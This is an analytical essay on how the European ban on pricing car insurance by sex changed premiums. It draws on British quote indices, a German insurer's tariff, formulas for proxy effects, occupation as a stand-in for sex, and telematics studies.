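Insurers had also warned that the ban would make customers as a group pay more. HM Treasury expected insurers to price cautiously, as if most of their customers belonged to the sex that cost more to insure. It expected competition to then bring prices down, but adverse selection to keep them above the old average.

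Oxera's 2011 article supported the warning with evidence from the Netherlands and Belgium, which had required unisex car insurance since 2008. Dutch 20-year-olds of both sexes paid about 80% more than 40-year-olds. In countries where insurers still priced on sex, young men paid 60–70% more than 40-year-old men, and young women paid 35–40% more than 40-year-old women. Oxera took this to suggest that unisex prices were well above a weighted average of the old male and female prices.

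But the Dutch figure was higher than even the men's figure elsewhere, and charging both sexes the average cost of their claims could not produce that. Either Dutch insurers added a large margin for young drivers, or they priced age differently for reasons unrelated to sex. Oxera cites claims data from Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium to argue that age affects claims similarly across countries, which makes the second explanation less likely. Dutch prices from before and after 2008 would have been much better evidence.

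In Uswitch's data on British car insurance, the average price fell by £39 for men and rose by £41 for women. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall average therefore stayed almost the same, contrary to the warning. The combined average for 17- and 18-year-olds rose by about 15%, but the Confused.com index suggests that any such increase was brief. In that index, the midpoint between young men's and young women's prices rose by 2% between the third quarter of 2012 and the first quarter of 2013, then fell by more than a fifth by the end of 2013.

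The average price for all drivers fell by about 15% between the third quarter of 2012 and the end of 2013. Claims reform and competition were pushing prices down, so that fall could hide a small extra cost from the ban, but probably not a large one. The warning was always least likely to come true in car insurance, because it is compulsory. Oxera itself found no clear evidence of additional costs in its December quotes and said that a longer series was needed. The British term life price is the industry's best evidence, but too many other things could explain it to settle the matter.

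### The widening gap between men's and women's averages

The gap between the average man's and the average woman's car insurance quote narrowed after the ban, then widened again. In the Confused.com index, it was £112 just before the ban and £27 in the first two quarters of 2013. It had reached £101 by the end of 2016, according to TWinFM's *Motor Insurance In Overdrive*. The newest figure, from Confused.com's *Has car insurance gone up?* (2026), is £136. The table also draws on Insurance Times' *And the gender gap gets narrower despite premium increases for males* and Confused.com's *Price index*.

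| Period | Men | Women | Gap | Gap as a share of women's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2012 | £807 | £695 | £112 | 16% |
| October–December 2013 | £671 | £610 | £61 | 10% |
| October–December 2016 | £812 | £711 | £101 | 14% |
| October–December 2024 | £894 | £732 | £162 | 22% |
| September 2026 | £764 | £628 | £136 | 22% |

Men are now quoted higher premiums, relative to women, than when insurers could price on sex. A general rise in premiums doesn't explain this, because men's average quote is lower in 2026 than in 2012.

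The £27 gap is a poor starting point for measuring the early widening. Karl Murphy of Towers Watson told Insurance Times that men had benefited from "corrective action" immediately after the ban, and that this had ended by late 2013, once most insurers had settled their unisex prices. The increase from £61 at the end of 2013 to £101 three years later is a fairer measure.

The size of the gap also varies between websites, presumably because they attract different customers. In January 2013 it was £98 on Comparethemarket, according to loveMONEY's *EU Gender Directive* (2017), and about £90 on Uswitch. Both were several times the Confused.com figure for that quarter. Comparethemarket's gap also widened, from 20% to 27% by the summer of 2017, so the trend is not limited to one site.

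The gaps in average premiums don't show that insurers broke the law, because the averages cover men and women who differ in their cars, jobs, mileage and driving records. The law requires equal quotes for applicants who differ only in sex. The Guardian reported a test in which the same application was submitted twice, with only the first name changed from a man's to a woman's, and the quotes were identical. Before the ban, the European Commission (2012) had told consumers that men and women might still sometimes pay different prices, and Oxera had warned in a 2010 report that other factors would reflect some of the risk associated with sex.

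In Uswitch's data, men aged 17 and 18 were quoted 76% more than women of the same age before the ban and 12% more after it, so most of that gap had come from pricing on sex. Among people aged 36 to 40, the gap was 31% before the ban and 29% after it, so pricing on sex can have explained little of it.

Quotes by customers' title show a similar pattern. *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, gives average Confused.com quotes for early 2025 of £1,695 for "Mr", £1,331 for "Miss", £863 for "Mrs" and £720 for "Ms". Confused.com and another site, Quotezone, both said that titles are not used to set prices. The quotes support this, since the gap between "Miss" and "Ms", both women's titles, is larger than the gap between "Mr" and "Miss". Age probably explains much of the gap between "Miss" and "Ms". In Quotezone's figures for 50-year-olds, "Miss" was higher than "Mr",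 at £699 against £650. The Confused.com amounts need caution because the "Mr" figure is about twice the men's average for the same quarter, as calculated from Confused.com's *Car insurance price index* (2026), and Which? does not explain the discrepancy.

A name-change test gives the imaginary man and woman the same car and job, so it cannot show whether insurers charge too much for cars and jobs that are more common among men. In the earlier engine example, changing the name would leave the £140 surcharge the same, even though £40 of it is a proxy effect.

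The same example shows how the average gap can widen with no change in the law or in the drivers. If the engine surcharge doubled to £280, the average gap would double from £28 to £56. The index cannot distinguish between three possible causes of a wider gap. Repairs to powerful cars might have become more expensive, which would justify a higher surcharge. Insurers might have added rating factors that together predict sex better, which would increase the proxy effect. The men and women who use comparison sites might also have become less alike.

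When an insurer first refits its model without sex, weight shifts onto other factors. According to Murphy, most insurers had completed the change to unisex prices by the end of 2013, so this one-off shift cannot by itself explain why the gap between men's and women's prices kept widening for another decade. Confused.com attributes the present gap to driving and claims history, mileage, occupation and men's more expensive cars, but does not calculate how much each contributes.

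Quotes also differ from what people pay. For the second quarter of 2026, Which? lists an average of £719 for the cheapest quotes on Confused.com and £566 for premiums recorded by the Association of British Insurers, which cover policies people bought, including renewals. If men with very high quotes are more likely to give up on a car or choose a cheaper one, the gap between men and women will be smaller in premiums paid than in quotes.

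## How much of the sex difference returns through other variables: a German car insurer

Measuring how much of the remaining difference between men and women is a proxy effect takes more than average quotes. It requires an insurer's own records, including each customer's sex, and a benchmark price in which each permitted factor counts only for its own effect, not for what it reveals about sex. Researchers in Munich applied such a benchmark to one German car insurer's prices from 2011, when German insurers could still price on sex.

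### The two pricing formulas

Let x stand for the permitted facts about a customer, such as age, car and mileage, and let d stand for sex. Let p(x, d) be the expected cost of claims for a customer with facts x and sex d. Leaving aside expenses and margin, an insurer allowed to price on sex charges p(x, d).

An insurer that complies by omission deletes d and refits its model. The new model predicts the average cost of everyone who shares the facts x:

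omission price = p(x, man) × P(man | x) + p(x, woman) × P(woman | x)

Here P(man | x) is the share of men among customers with the facts x. The insurer never has to calculate it. If 70% of the people who insure a certain car are men, then 70% of the records used to set that car's price are men's, which moves the price towards men's costs.

Averaging out uses the share of men in the whole portfolio, P(man), for every customer:

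averaged price = p(x, man) × P(man) + p(x, woman) × P(woman)

Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed this method in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* and tried it on data from an American programme that profiles unemployed workers. The insurer first fits a model that includes sex. It then works out what each customer would pay as a man and as a woman, and charges a weighted average of the two, so the customer's own sex does not affect the price.

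Subtracting the averaged price from the omission price leaves the proxy effect:

proxy effect = [p(x, man) − p(x, woman)] × [P(man | x) − P(man)]

The first bracket is the difference that sex makes to the cost of otherwise similar customers. The second is the information that x carries about sex. As Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026) set out in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, the proxy effect is zero if either bracket is zero. A car model that only men drive therefore produces no proxy effect if men and women who drive alike cost the insurer the same. Claims can also differ greatly by sex without a proxy effect, if men and women have the same mix of cars, ages and mileage.

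In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (2022), Lindholm, Richman and colleagues derive essentially the same averaging rule from probability theory and show that it works with any statistical model. They adapt it to neural networks in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022). Their opening example uses invented health insurance data in which 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers are women, and women claim more often than men. Smoking itself has a small effect, raising claim frequency by 13% among women and 5% among men. Yet an insurer that omits sex finds that smokers claim 30% more often than non-smokers, because most smokers in the data are women. With the averaging rule, the difference is 9%. Smoking would pass the European Commission's test of being a true risk factor in its own right, but about 70% of the surcharge on smokers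 would arise because smoking acts as a proxy for sex.

### Oxera's engine-size example

A worked example that Oxera published in March 2011, after the Test-Achats judgment, shows what the two formulas do to the gap between men and women. An insurer has 100 male and 100 female customers. Seventy of the men drive 3-litre cars and 70 of the women drive 1-litre cars, so each type of car has 100 drivers. Cover for a 3-litre car costs £3,000 for a man and £2,000 for a woman, and cover for a 1-litre car costs £1,500 and £1,000. (Oxera's text says that men pay twice as much as women, but its table and calculations use half as much again.)

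When the insurer omits sex, 3-litre cover costs £2,700 (70% of £3,000 plus 30% of £2,000) and 1-litre cover costs £1,150. A 3-litre car used to cost either sex twice as much to insure as a 1-litre car, and now costs 2.35 times as much. Averaging out weights men's and women's prices equally for each car, because half of all customers are men. This gives £2,500 and £1,250, so the 3-litre car still costs twice as much to insure.

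| Pricing method | Average man pays | Average woman pays | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex allowed | £2,550 | £1,300 | £1,250 |
| Omission | £2,235 | £1,615 | £620 |
| Averaging out | £2,125 | £1,625 | £500 |

The £500 gap exists because more men have cars with large engines. A ban on pricing by sex can remove the other £750 of the original gap. If the insurer omits sex from its pricing model, £120 of that £750, or 16%, returns through other variables.

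That percentage is the product of two numbers. Engine size can bring only 40% of the sex difference into the price, because men are 70% of the drivers with one engine size and 30% of those with the other. Men and women also differ by only 40 percentage points in how often they drive the larger car. The product is 16%, which is the square of the correlation between sex and engine size, 0.4. The 4% and 64% in the examples about engines and drivers' weight at the start were calculated the same way. Because the share is a square, it rises from very little when the correlation is weak to nearly everything when it is strong. If 99% of 3-litre drivers were men and 99% of 1-litre drivers were women, 96% of the removable gap would return. The one woman with a 3-litre car would pay £2,990 instead of £2,000, so she would lose far more from the ban than any other woman.

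In this example, the insurer's claims average £1,925 per customer. Omission collects exactly that, but averaging out collects only £1,875. Sex makes a difference of £1,000 for 3-litre cars, where men are most common, and only £500 for 1-litre cars. Treating both groups as half male therefore loses £200 on each 3-litre policy and gains only £100 on each 1-litre policy. Averaging out would collect the right total if sex added the same amount to the cost of every car. Otherwise it can collect too little or too much, and the insurer has to correct its prices. Adding £50 to every premium leaves the gap between men and women at £500, while raising every premium by 2.7% widens it to £513.

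Oxera calls the averaged prices "not sustainable" because they correct the total but not the prices of the separate groups. Suppose one insurer averages out and a rival leaves sex out of its pricing. The rival sells 1-litre cover for £100 less and takes those customers. The first insurer is left with 3-litre drivers, who pay £2,500 and cost £2,700. If the law required every insurer to average out, rivals could not undercut in this way, but small cars would still be profitable and large ones would lose money, so every insurer would have a reason to advertise to owners of small cars. Oxera's remedies are payments between insurers' risk pools or a ban on every factor that correlates with sex, though it considers such a ban very costly, if not impossible.

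Averaging out does not address the £500 gap, so some critics may object that it does too little. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) compares averaging out with the barycentre model, which adjusts prices until men and women as groups face the same spread of premiums. This would close the £500 gap. But the adjustment depends on the customer's sex, so a man and a woman with the same car could pay different prices, which the European ban forbids.

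### The German insurer's prices by age

The Munich researchers Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014) wanted to know where a real tariff would fall between these results. In *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, they used 36,362 policies for third-party liability cover, which German law requires for every car. They kept only policies with a single driver, so that the policyholder's sex was the driver's sex. Men paid an average of €470 a year and women €457, although the men's cars were more powerful, at 84 kilowatts against 68.

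The researchers first regressed the annual premium on sex and on the factors the insurer used, including the type of car, region, mileage, garage, engine power and no-claims class. They let the effect of sex differ by age group. The estimates below compare women with men of the same age who match them on all the other factors.

| Age | Woman's annual premium compared with a similar man's |
|---|---|
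| 17–20 | €85 lower |
| 21–25 | €129 lower |
| 26–30 | €9 lower |
| 31–65 | €3 to €10 higher |
| 66–70 | €18 higher |
| 71–75 | €37 higher |
| 76–80 | €31 higher |
| 81–85 | €42 higher |

The figure for the youngest group is based on little more than 100 drivers, but the one for ages 21 to 25 is based on about 1,500 and is large for an insurer whose average premium was below €500. The difference reverses in old age, so a ban would help older women as well as young men. Oxera's *Risk based pricing* (2018) found much the same pattern on the German comparison site Check24, where men and women aged 40 paid equal premiums and the difference was mainly among young drivers.

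More than four-fifths of the policies belonged to people aged 26 to 65, for whom sex made almost no difference to the price. A ban on pricing by sex could therefore change little for most customers, whichever method the insurer used.

### What omission restored

Next, the researchers removed sex from the regression and compared the new prices with prices averaged across the sexes. The prices were almost identical in middle age but diverged for very young and very old drivers. The gap was largest for young women, who paid less when sex was omitted than they would have under averaging. The proxy effect therefore returned part of their old discount, and young men who drove cars typical of young men paid for it.

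Aseervatham and colleagues plot these differences by age without stating them in euros, but their correlations allow a rough estimate. Among drivers aged 21 to 25, the correlation between sex and engine power was 0.31, the highest they report for any factor and age group. Its square is 9%, so engine power alone could restore about €12 a year of the €129 if the insurer set its weight separately for this age group. Women of that age also had newer cars, which could add a few euros. Among people aged 41 to 45, the same calculation gives about 30 cents.

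The researchers suggest that proxy effects were small overall because sex was only weakly correlated with the other factors. For middle-aged drivers, this is at most a partial explanation. The correlation with engine power was still 0.24 at ages 31 to 35, not far below its peak, but there was almost no sex difference in price at that age for engine power to restore. If another insurer charged middle-aged men and women very different prices, the same correlation could produce a noticeable proxy effect.

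Their other evidence is the model's fit, the share of the variation in premiums that it explains. With premiums in logarithms, which suited the data best, the share was 0.839 with sex and 0.836 without it. This small fall is weak evidence for their conclusion that other variables had easily replaced sex. Sex made a large difference to the price for only about 4% of policies, so removing it would barely have reduced the fit even if no other variable had replaced it. A comparison with the fit of the averaged prices would have been more informative, but the paper does not report one.

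The researchers also departed from the formula for averaging out in a way that hides part of the proxy effect. They used each age group's own share of men instead of the share in the whole portfolio. Men held 65% of all policies but only about 38% of those for ages 21 to 25, so when sex is left out of the regression, young drivers as a group benefit from being mostly women. In that regression, drivers aged 21 to 25 pay €88 more than those aged 31 to 35. The difference is €123 if the model with sex is averaged over the whole portfolio's mix of men and women. Age therefore acts as a proxy for sex and saves every young driver, male or female, about €35 a year.

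This effect doesn't widen the gap between a man and a woman of the same age, so a study of that gap can reasonably leave it out. But it is nearly three times as large as the €12 estimate for engine power. It also makes the amount the company charges for being young depend on how many young women it insures.

### How interaction terms strengthen the effect

An interaction term lets the weight on one factor depend on another, so that a powerful engine can add more to a 22-year-old's premium than to a 50-year-old's. Insurers have good reason to use these terms, because powerful cars may well be more dangerous in inexperienced hands. But the terms also make it easier for permitted factors to act as proxies for sex.

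In the German data, young men used to pay more than young women, and older men used to pay less than older women. Men had more powerful cars at nearly every age. If engine power has a single weight for all drivers, raising it helps recover the surcharge on young men but also raises premiums for older men, who should be paying less. Because these effects oppose each other, removing sex raised the weight only from €0.294 to €0.306 per kilowatt. Men aged 21 to 25 had cars about 19 kilowatts more powerful than women their age did, so the increase restored only about 23 cents of the €129 surcharge.

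If each age group has its own engine weight, the engine surcharge can rise for young drivers and fall for old ones, and engine power can then restore closer to €12. The researchers estimated a version of this model in which age interacts with engine power, mileage, the age of the car and the length of ownership. Removing sex from that version raised the engine weight for drivers aged 17 to 20 by 10%, compared with 4% when all ages share a single weight, but the 10% estimate is imprecise because there were so few drivers of that age.

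The fit of the models supports this. Removing sex lowers the explained share by 0.0026 in the model without interactions and by 0.0019 in the model with them, so the interactions recover about a quarter of the lost predictive power. They use only lawful factors, and an insurer could add them merely to price more accurately. A regulator enforcing a rule that bans only the sex variable would have no reason to question them.

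However, a regulator that held data on sex could check for the effect. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes the test, which is to put the protected attribute back into the regression and see whether the weights on the other variables shift. The engine weights above illustrate both the test and a weakness in it. The shift of 0.012 looks trivial when the weight is the same at every age, but not when it can vary by age. The test can therefore miss a proxy effect if the regulator's regression is simpler than the insurer's tariff.

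To test the effect of stronger correlations, the researchers simulated a market in which they could set the correlation between sex and another rating factor. They measured the returned share as in Oxera's example, with averaged prices as 0% and the original sex-based prices as 100%. At a correlation of 0.6, omitting sex restored about 30% of the gap, compared with the 36% predicted by the squaring rule. Oxera has an example with the same correlation, in which men drive 80% of the red cars and women 80% of the blue ones, and colour has no effect on accidents. When sex is omitted, insurance costs £1,400 for a red car and £1,100 for a blue one, which on average restores 36% of the original £500 difference between men and women.

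No single factor in the German data came close to a correlation of 0.6 with sex. But several factors together can predict sex much better than any one alone. The regressions also did not include the driver's occupation, which British insurers use and which differs sharply between men and women.

### How far the German result applies

The study describes a calculation that an insurer could have made in 2011, not how any insurer actually responded to the ban. The researchers assumed that companies would choose omission, because it predicts claims better than averaging out, and that men and women would keep buying in the same proportions. They added no margin for uncertainty. Demirci's study of California covers the years before and after a ban, so it is better evidence of how insurers change their weights.

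The researchers turned to premiums after the claims data proved too thin. They had first tried to predict the number of accidents per policy from the same factors, but few drivers have an accident in any one year, and the researchers could not distinguish the effects of sex and nearly all the other factors from chance. Premiums vary much less randomly because the insurer has averaged over its larger history of claims. The journal version of *How Do Unisex Rating Regulations Affect Gender Differences in Insurance Premiums?* (2015) defends the substitution with a further simulation, in which the insurer leaves out some causes of claims and includes an irrelevant factor. In that simulation, removing the sensitive variable changed the other weights identically whether the researchers used claims or the insurer's predicted prices.

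That defence applies to an insurer that charges what its model predicts. If the German company had discounted young women's premiums to win customers, as British insurers apparently did in 2012, the €129 would include the discount. A tariff is a fixed formula, so a regression with the right factors and interactions should reproduce it almost perfectly. This one explained only 84% of the variation, so the insurer's real formula was probably more complicated than the regression, and a more complicated formula gives proxies more ways to stand in for sex.

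Abootalebi and colleagues checked this using claims data. Their first data set contains about 100,000 car liability policies. Women's expected property damage claims were 33% lower than those of similar men, but age was the only factor that clearly helped predict sex, and only weakly. When sex was omitted, individual customers' prices were very close to the averaged prices. When the researchers made the link between age and sex ten times as strong, the proxy effects also grew about tenfold, but age still influenced prices mainly through its own relation to claims.

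The second data set contains 172,559 policies from a European insurer that did not disclose the type of insurance or the meaning of its 11 rating factors. Women claimed 7.7% more often than similar men. A model using the 11 factors predicted a customer's sex with 58% accuracy, and the portfolio was split almost evenly between men and women. The researchers then changed one factor at a time for 1,000 customers and divided each price change into the factor's own effect and its proxy effect. The median proxy effect was 0.24% of the average premium, compared with 9.6% for the factors' own effects.

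In this portfolio, one of the most important categories lowered a customer's expected claims but was more common among women, who claimed more than men. Leaving out sex therefore made the discount for that category too small. Proxy effects can narrow the average gap between men and women as well as widen it, so a small gap after a ban does not prove that there are no proxy effects.

Proxy effects for sex are small in all three portfolios, at least outside the youngest and oldest groups of drivers. But Abootalebi and colleagues warn against generalising from their portfolio, because the link between sex and the permitted factors varies with the type of insurance and the company's customers. Other studies they cite found strong proxy effects for ethnicity in car insurance.

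Anyone who wants to repeat these measurements needs to know customers' sex, and so does an insurer that wants to average out its effect. Aseervatham and colleagues call this ironic, because a law against using sex in pricing would have to ensure that insurers kept asking customers their sex. The European ban does not require this, and a company that stops asking can no longer calculate its own proxy effect.

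## What British car insurers used in place of sex: occupation and driving data

The German researchers had no data on occupation. British car insurers ask for it, and many jobs are done almost entirely by one sex, so insurers could use occupation to reproduce much of the price difference they used to base on sex. They can also measure driving directly with telematics, which are devices or phone apps that record how far, when, where and sometimes how a customer drives. Both kinds of data differ between men and women, but only occupation looks much like a proxy for sex.

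### Quotes for dental nurses and plasterers

Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, compared British car insurance quotes from before and after the ban. Quotes for 21-year-old dental nurses, most of whom are women, fell by about 10%, while quotes for 21-year-old plasterers and civil engineers, most of whom are men, rose by about 13%. He found no such pattern at older ages.

A young plasterer's quote rose by about a quarter relative to a young dental nurse's, whereas a general change in car insurance prices would have moved quotes for all three jobs in the same direction. The age pattern also fits the idea that occupation was standing in for sex, since sex made a large difference to costs at 21 and a small one in middle age. If insurers had learned something new about plasterers, quotes for 40-year-old plasterers would probably have risen too.

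The size of the changes is also plausible. In 2011, one large insurer charged a 22-year-old man £900 and a woman of the same age £700, according to Schmeiser and colleagues. With equal numbers of each, an insurer with no information about sex would charge everyone £800. If it priced on occupation instead, it would charge £710 for a job in which 95% of drivers are women and £890 for one in which 95% are men. Those prices are 11% below and above £800, close to McDonald's figures. The old gap was wider than this among British teenagers, and if it was also wider at 21, changes of 10% and 13% would restore a smaller share of it.

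### The industry's defence of occupation

The industry had defended its use of occupation before McDonald's study. The AA's premium index suggested that insurers were giving more weight to occupation and other factors now that they could not use sex. ITIJ's *Industry adapts to gender rule* dates the index's release to the end of January, apparently in 2013. The credit rating agency Fitch responded in Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*, arguing that insurers can learn about a person's driving habits and lifestyle from their job, and that insurers had long used occupation.

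Fitch's evidence was a 2011 Confused.com survey. Harbour pilots, who are mostly men, were quoted less than state-enrolled nurses, who are mostly women. Owners of mobile discos were quoted the most, and they probably drive late at night, when fatal accidents are most common. Occupation can also affect costs in ways unrelated to driving. *Sheila's Wheels within Sheila's Wheels*, an essay about the ban, describes an actuary who said his company would hardly insure anyone in the theatre because backstage staff gave lifts to visiting musicians, whose instruments could be worth a fortune.

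These examples make a good case for pricing on occupation. They cannot show whether its weight changed after the ban, because they date from 2011, when British insurers could still price on sex and did not need a proxy for it. Harbour pilots may also be older than nurses, since the job takes years of experience at sea. Fitch explained why plasterers might pay more than dental nurses at any time, whereas McDonald found that the difference grew when the ban took effect. Both can be right if plasterers pay more partly because of the occupation itself and partly because it is a proxy for sex.

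Claims records could separate the two parts. If plastering itself goes with costly driving, young women who work as plasterers should cost more to insure than young women who work as dental nurses. If the surcharge is a proxy effect, the two groups should cost about the same. But a proxy effect would be largest in the jobs with the fewest members of the other sex, so even a big insurer might have too few female plasterers to make the comparison.

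Where claims are too few, quotes for a wide range of jobs would help. If insurers used occupation in place of sex, the change in each job's quote at age 21 should follow the share of women in that job, but the change at 40 should not. An insurer could also fit its model with and without sex and compare the weights on occupation. Mahony's *New research could deliver fairer insurance deals for customers* announces a tool from London's Bayes Business School that measures such effects, and gives occupation as an example of a proxy for sex.

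### Whether a surcharge on plasterers is lawful

A male and a female plasterer of the same age get the same quote, so the surcharge is not direct discrimination. A presentation to the Society of Actuaries in Ireland (2012) makes the same point about cars, where a man who complains about the premium on his high-performance car must compare himself with a woman who has a similar car. It then discusses whether this defence always works, using the example of men with size 5 shoes. An insurer that priced on shoe size would also charge men and women with the same shoe size the same premium. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in its note on the Kokott opinion and the judgment, considers such pricing unlawful.

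A plasterer would therefore have to claim indirect discrimination. He could easily show that the surcharge falls mainly on men. The law firm William Fry says that under Irish law the insurer must then prove that it did not discriminate or had a legitimate justification. In Britain, Citizens Advice's *What to do about Discriminatory Pricing* similarly argues that the Equality Act 2010 obliges insurers to explain and justify unequal outcomes, though its research concerned ethnicity.

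Charging more for higher risk is a legitimate aim, so the case would depend on whether the surcharge is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue it. The Irish presentation treats a powerful engine as a clear case and nursing as a doubtful one, because a nurse's lower premium might reflect the job or the sex of most nurses. Pinsent Masons warns that a higher premium for builders could be indirect discrimination even if builders do crash more often.

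Suppose young plasterers cost insurers 5% more than other drivers of the same age and sex. Suppose also that the surcharge for plasterers rises to 19% when an insurer omits sex from its pricing. The insurer can produce accurate claims records showing that young plasterers cost 19% more than the average young driver, but most of that excess arises because the plasterers are men.

The only test in the European Commission's guideline is whether occupation is a true risk factor in its own right, and at 5% it is. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) reads the guideline as permitting proxies for sex even when they cause indirect discrimination. That reading is too generous to insurers, since the directive still requires them to justify indirect discrimination. An insurer that knows its customers' sex could average out its effect and charge plasterers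 only the 5%, so it would have trouble showing that the other 14 points are necessary. It could reply with Oxera's point that rivals omitting sex would undercut it, but it is uncertain how a court would weigh that reply.

### Quotes by title

Comparison sites also cite occupation as one reason for the remaining gap between men's and women's average quotes. Which? obtained average quotes by age and title from the comparison site Quotezone for early 2025.

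| Title | Aged 30 | Aged 40 | Aged 50 | Aged 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr | £1,127 | £918 | £650 | £481 |
| Mrs | £953 | £787 | £560 | £398 |
| Miss | £900 | £694 | £699 | £404 |
| Ms | £814 | £731 | £520 | £381 |

Quotes for "Mr" are 16% to 21% higher than for "Mrs" at every age. Marriage does not explain this gap at 30 or 40, because quotes for "Miss" are even lower than for "Mrs" at those ages. A proxy effect probably explains little of it either, because the gap is about as large in middle age as at 30. So most of the gap must come from other differences between the men and women who ask for quotes.

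People at the price comparison sites, which don't set premiums themselves, give much the same explanation. Greg Wilson, Quotezone's chief executive, mentions occupation, mileage, claims and convictions. Rhydian Jones of Confused.com says women are slightly more likely than men to have made a claim, but that men's claims and convictions are more serious. Men are twice as likely to have severe convictions, such as those for careless driving or driving under the influence.

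*Sheila's Wheels within Sheila's Wheels* takes the wider gap as a sign that women had always deserved a larger discount than they got. A reader replied that the ban was meant to stop insurers from stereotyping drivers by sex, not to equalise averages, and that a man can now get the same low premium as a woman. The reader is right about convictions, since a man with a clean record does not pay for other men's offences. But if McDonald's pattern is a proxy effect, a careful young plasterer of either sex still pays more because of young men's accidents.

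### Whether sex still predicts claims once driving is measured

With telematics, an insurer can base a careful plasterer's premium on their own driving. *Telematics and Gender Discrimination* (Ayuso, Guillen and Pérez-Marín, 2016) tested whether sex adds anything to such data. The study followed 8,198 drivers under 30 from 2009, when they bought a telematics policy from a Spanish insurer, to the end of 2011. The men drove an average of 34 kilometres a day and the women 28. Men also drove a larger share of their distance at night (8.4% against 6.1%) and above the speed limit (9.1% against 7.1%).

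The researchers modelled the time until each driver's first at-fault accident. Men still had their first accident significantly sooner than women after the model accounted for driving experience, the age of the car, and the shares of driving in towns, at night and above the speed limit. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added kilometres per day. Distance therefore explained more of the gap between men and women than speeding or night driving did. Almost thirty years earlier, in Montana, the National Organization for Women had made a similar argument about mileage without such measurements.

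*Unraveling the predictive power of telematics data in car insurance pricing* (Verbelen, Antonio and Claeskens, 2017) reached the same conclusion using data on 10,406 policyholders of a Belgian insurer whose product was aimed at young drivers. Between 2010 and 2014, these customers drove 297 million kilometres and made 1,481 at-fault claims. In a model with only the usual rating factors, women had 16% fewer claims than similar men. The researchers then tried every combination of the usual factors and the telematics data, which covered distance, type of road and time of day. None of the best models with both kinds of data included sex.

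The women in this sample drove 15,409 kilometres a year and the men 18,570. If claims rose in proportion to distance, that difference alone would give women 17% fewer claims, almost exactly the difference the usual model attributed to sex. Claims actually rise somewhat less than in proportion, so the roads people used and the times of day they drove probably explain part of the difference too. Sex dropped out of the model even though the devices did not record speed, braking or cornering. Much of the effect of postcode also disappeared, because the insurer could see how much people drove in towns.

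A factor that drops out of a model may still have some effect. Verbelen and colleagues kept a factor only if it improved the model's fit by more than a set penalty. With 1,481 claims, the statistical error in comparing men and women is roughly 5%, so they could have dropped sex despite an observed difference of up to about 7%. Both studies also looked at how often or how soon drivers had accidents, but not at what the accidents cost. Young men's accidents are more expensive on average, so sex might still help predict the cost of a claim.

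The same driving habits may also carry different risks for men and women. In separate models for each sex, Ayuso and colleagues found that speeding brought forward men's first accident but had no significant effect for women, while night driving had a significant effect only for women. A second paper by the same researchers, Ayuso, Guillén and Pérez Marín (2016), also reports that driving patterns affect men's and women's risk differently. If speeding does raise men's risk more, a unisex charge for it would be too low for men and too high for women. However, the effects for men and women could be similar in size even if only one is significant. Verbelen and colleagues tested directly whether other factors worked differently for men and women. Allowing for such differences did not improve their model once it included telematics data, but they could not test speeding.

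Newer research adds little about sex itself. *Balancing Risk Assessment and Social Fairness* (Boucher and Pigeon, 2024) used 100,000 synthetic policies modelled on those of a large Canadian insurer, then checked its main results on the original data. Telematics reduced the effect of sex on both the number and the cost of claims, but that effect was already small and not statistically significant. In the synthetic data, adding telematics also made age unimportant, though credit score remained somewhat important.

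Only 10–15% of the Canadian insurer's customers had chosen telematics. Boucher and Pigeon describe them as mostly technology enthusiasts and young or risky drivers attracted by a discount. The Spanish and Belgian drivers had also agreed to be tracked, and most were young. Sex affected the price most for young drivers, so the results are useful, but they may not hold for young people who refuse a device.

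### Whether the ban spread telematics

A ban on pricing by sex gives insurers a reason to measure driving, because a rival with better data could restore the discount that a young woman who drives little has lost. Ayuso has pointed to usage-based insurance as one of the easier ways for car insurers to make up for losing sex as a rating factor. At least one British insurer took this approach. Drive Like a Girl was launched in response to the ban and accepted customers of either sex if they installed a black box, according to Ledger Insights' *The impact of tech on insurance discrimination*.

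The spread of telematics elsewhere suggests that other causes mattered more than the ban. Verbelen and colleagues report over 7.9 million telematics policies in the United States, where most states still allowed pricing on sex, compared with over 5 million in Italy and 860,000 in Britain. In Italy, a 2012 decree encouraged insurers to offer telematics, and by June 2016 about 15% of policies used it. In Spain, which was under the same European ban, demand was still low in 2016.

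Verbelen and colleagues attribute early adoption of black-box policies to high premiums for young drivers, strong competition, fraud and car theft. The ban may have contributed in Britain by raising young women's premiums. Comparing sales of these policies to young women and young men before and after December 2012 would be a better test, since the ban raised prices only for the women.

### Telling a proxy from a measurement

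Occupation can serve as a proxy for sex, while distance driven directly measures something insurers once used sex to estimate. Both can be equally correlated with sex, so a regulator could easily mistake one kind of variable for the other.

Suppose two insurers each have equal numbers of men and women as customers. Customers who drive long distances cost £900 a year and the others cost £600, whatever their sex. 70% of men and 30% of women drive long distances, so the average man costs £810 and the average woman £690. One insurer measures distance and charges £900 or £600. The other prices on occupation instead, with one price for builders' trades and another for office jobs. 70% of men and 30% of women work in the trades, but among people of the same sex, tradespeople drive no further than office workers. Without using sex, this insurer charges tradespeople £774 and office workers £726.

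| What a regulator might check | Insurer using distance | Insurer using occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Like-for-like gap between men and women | £0 | £0 |
| Correlation of the rating factor with sex | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gap between the average man's and woman's price | £120 | £19 |
| Price difference due to the factor | £300 | £48 |
| The same difference when sex is added to the model | £300 | £0 |

Only putting sex back into the model would distinguish the two insurers. Submitting the same application under a man's and a woman's name would reveal nothing about either, and testing how well each insurer's factor predicts sex would give the same result for both. Comparing men's and women's average prices would make the insurer that measures distance look suspect, although its prices contain no proxy effect, while the proxy effect accounts for the whole difference at the other insurer.

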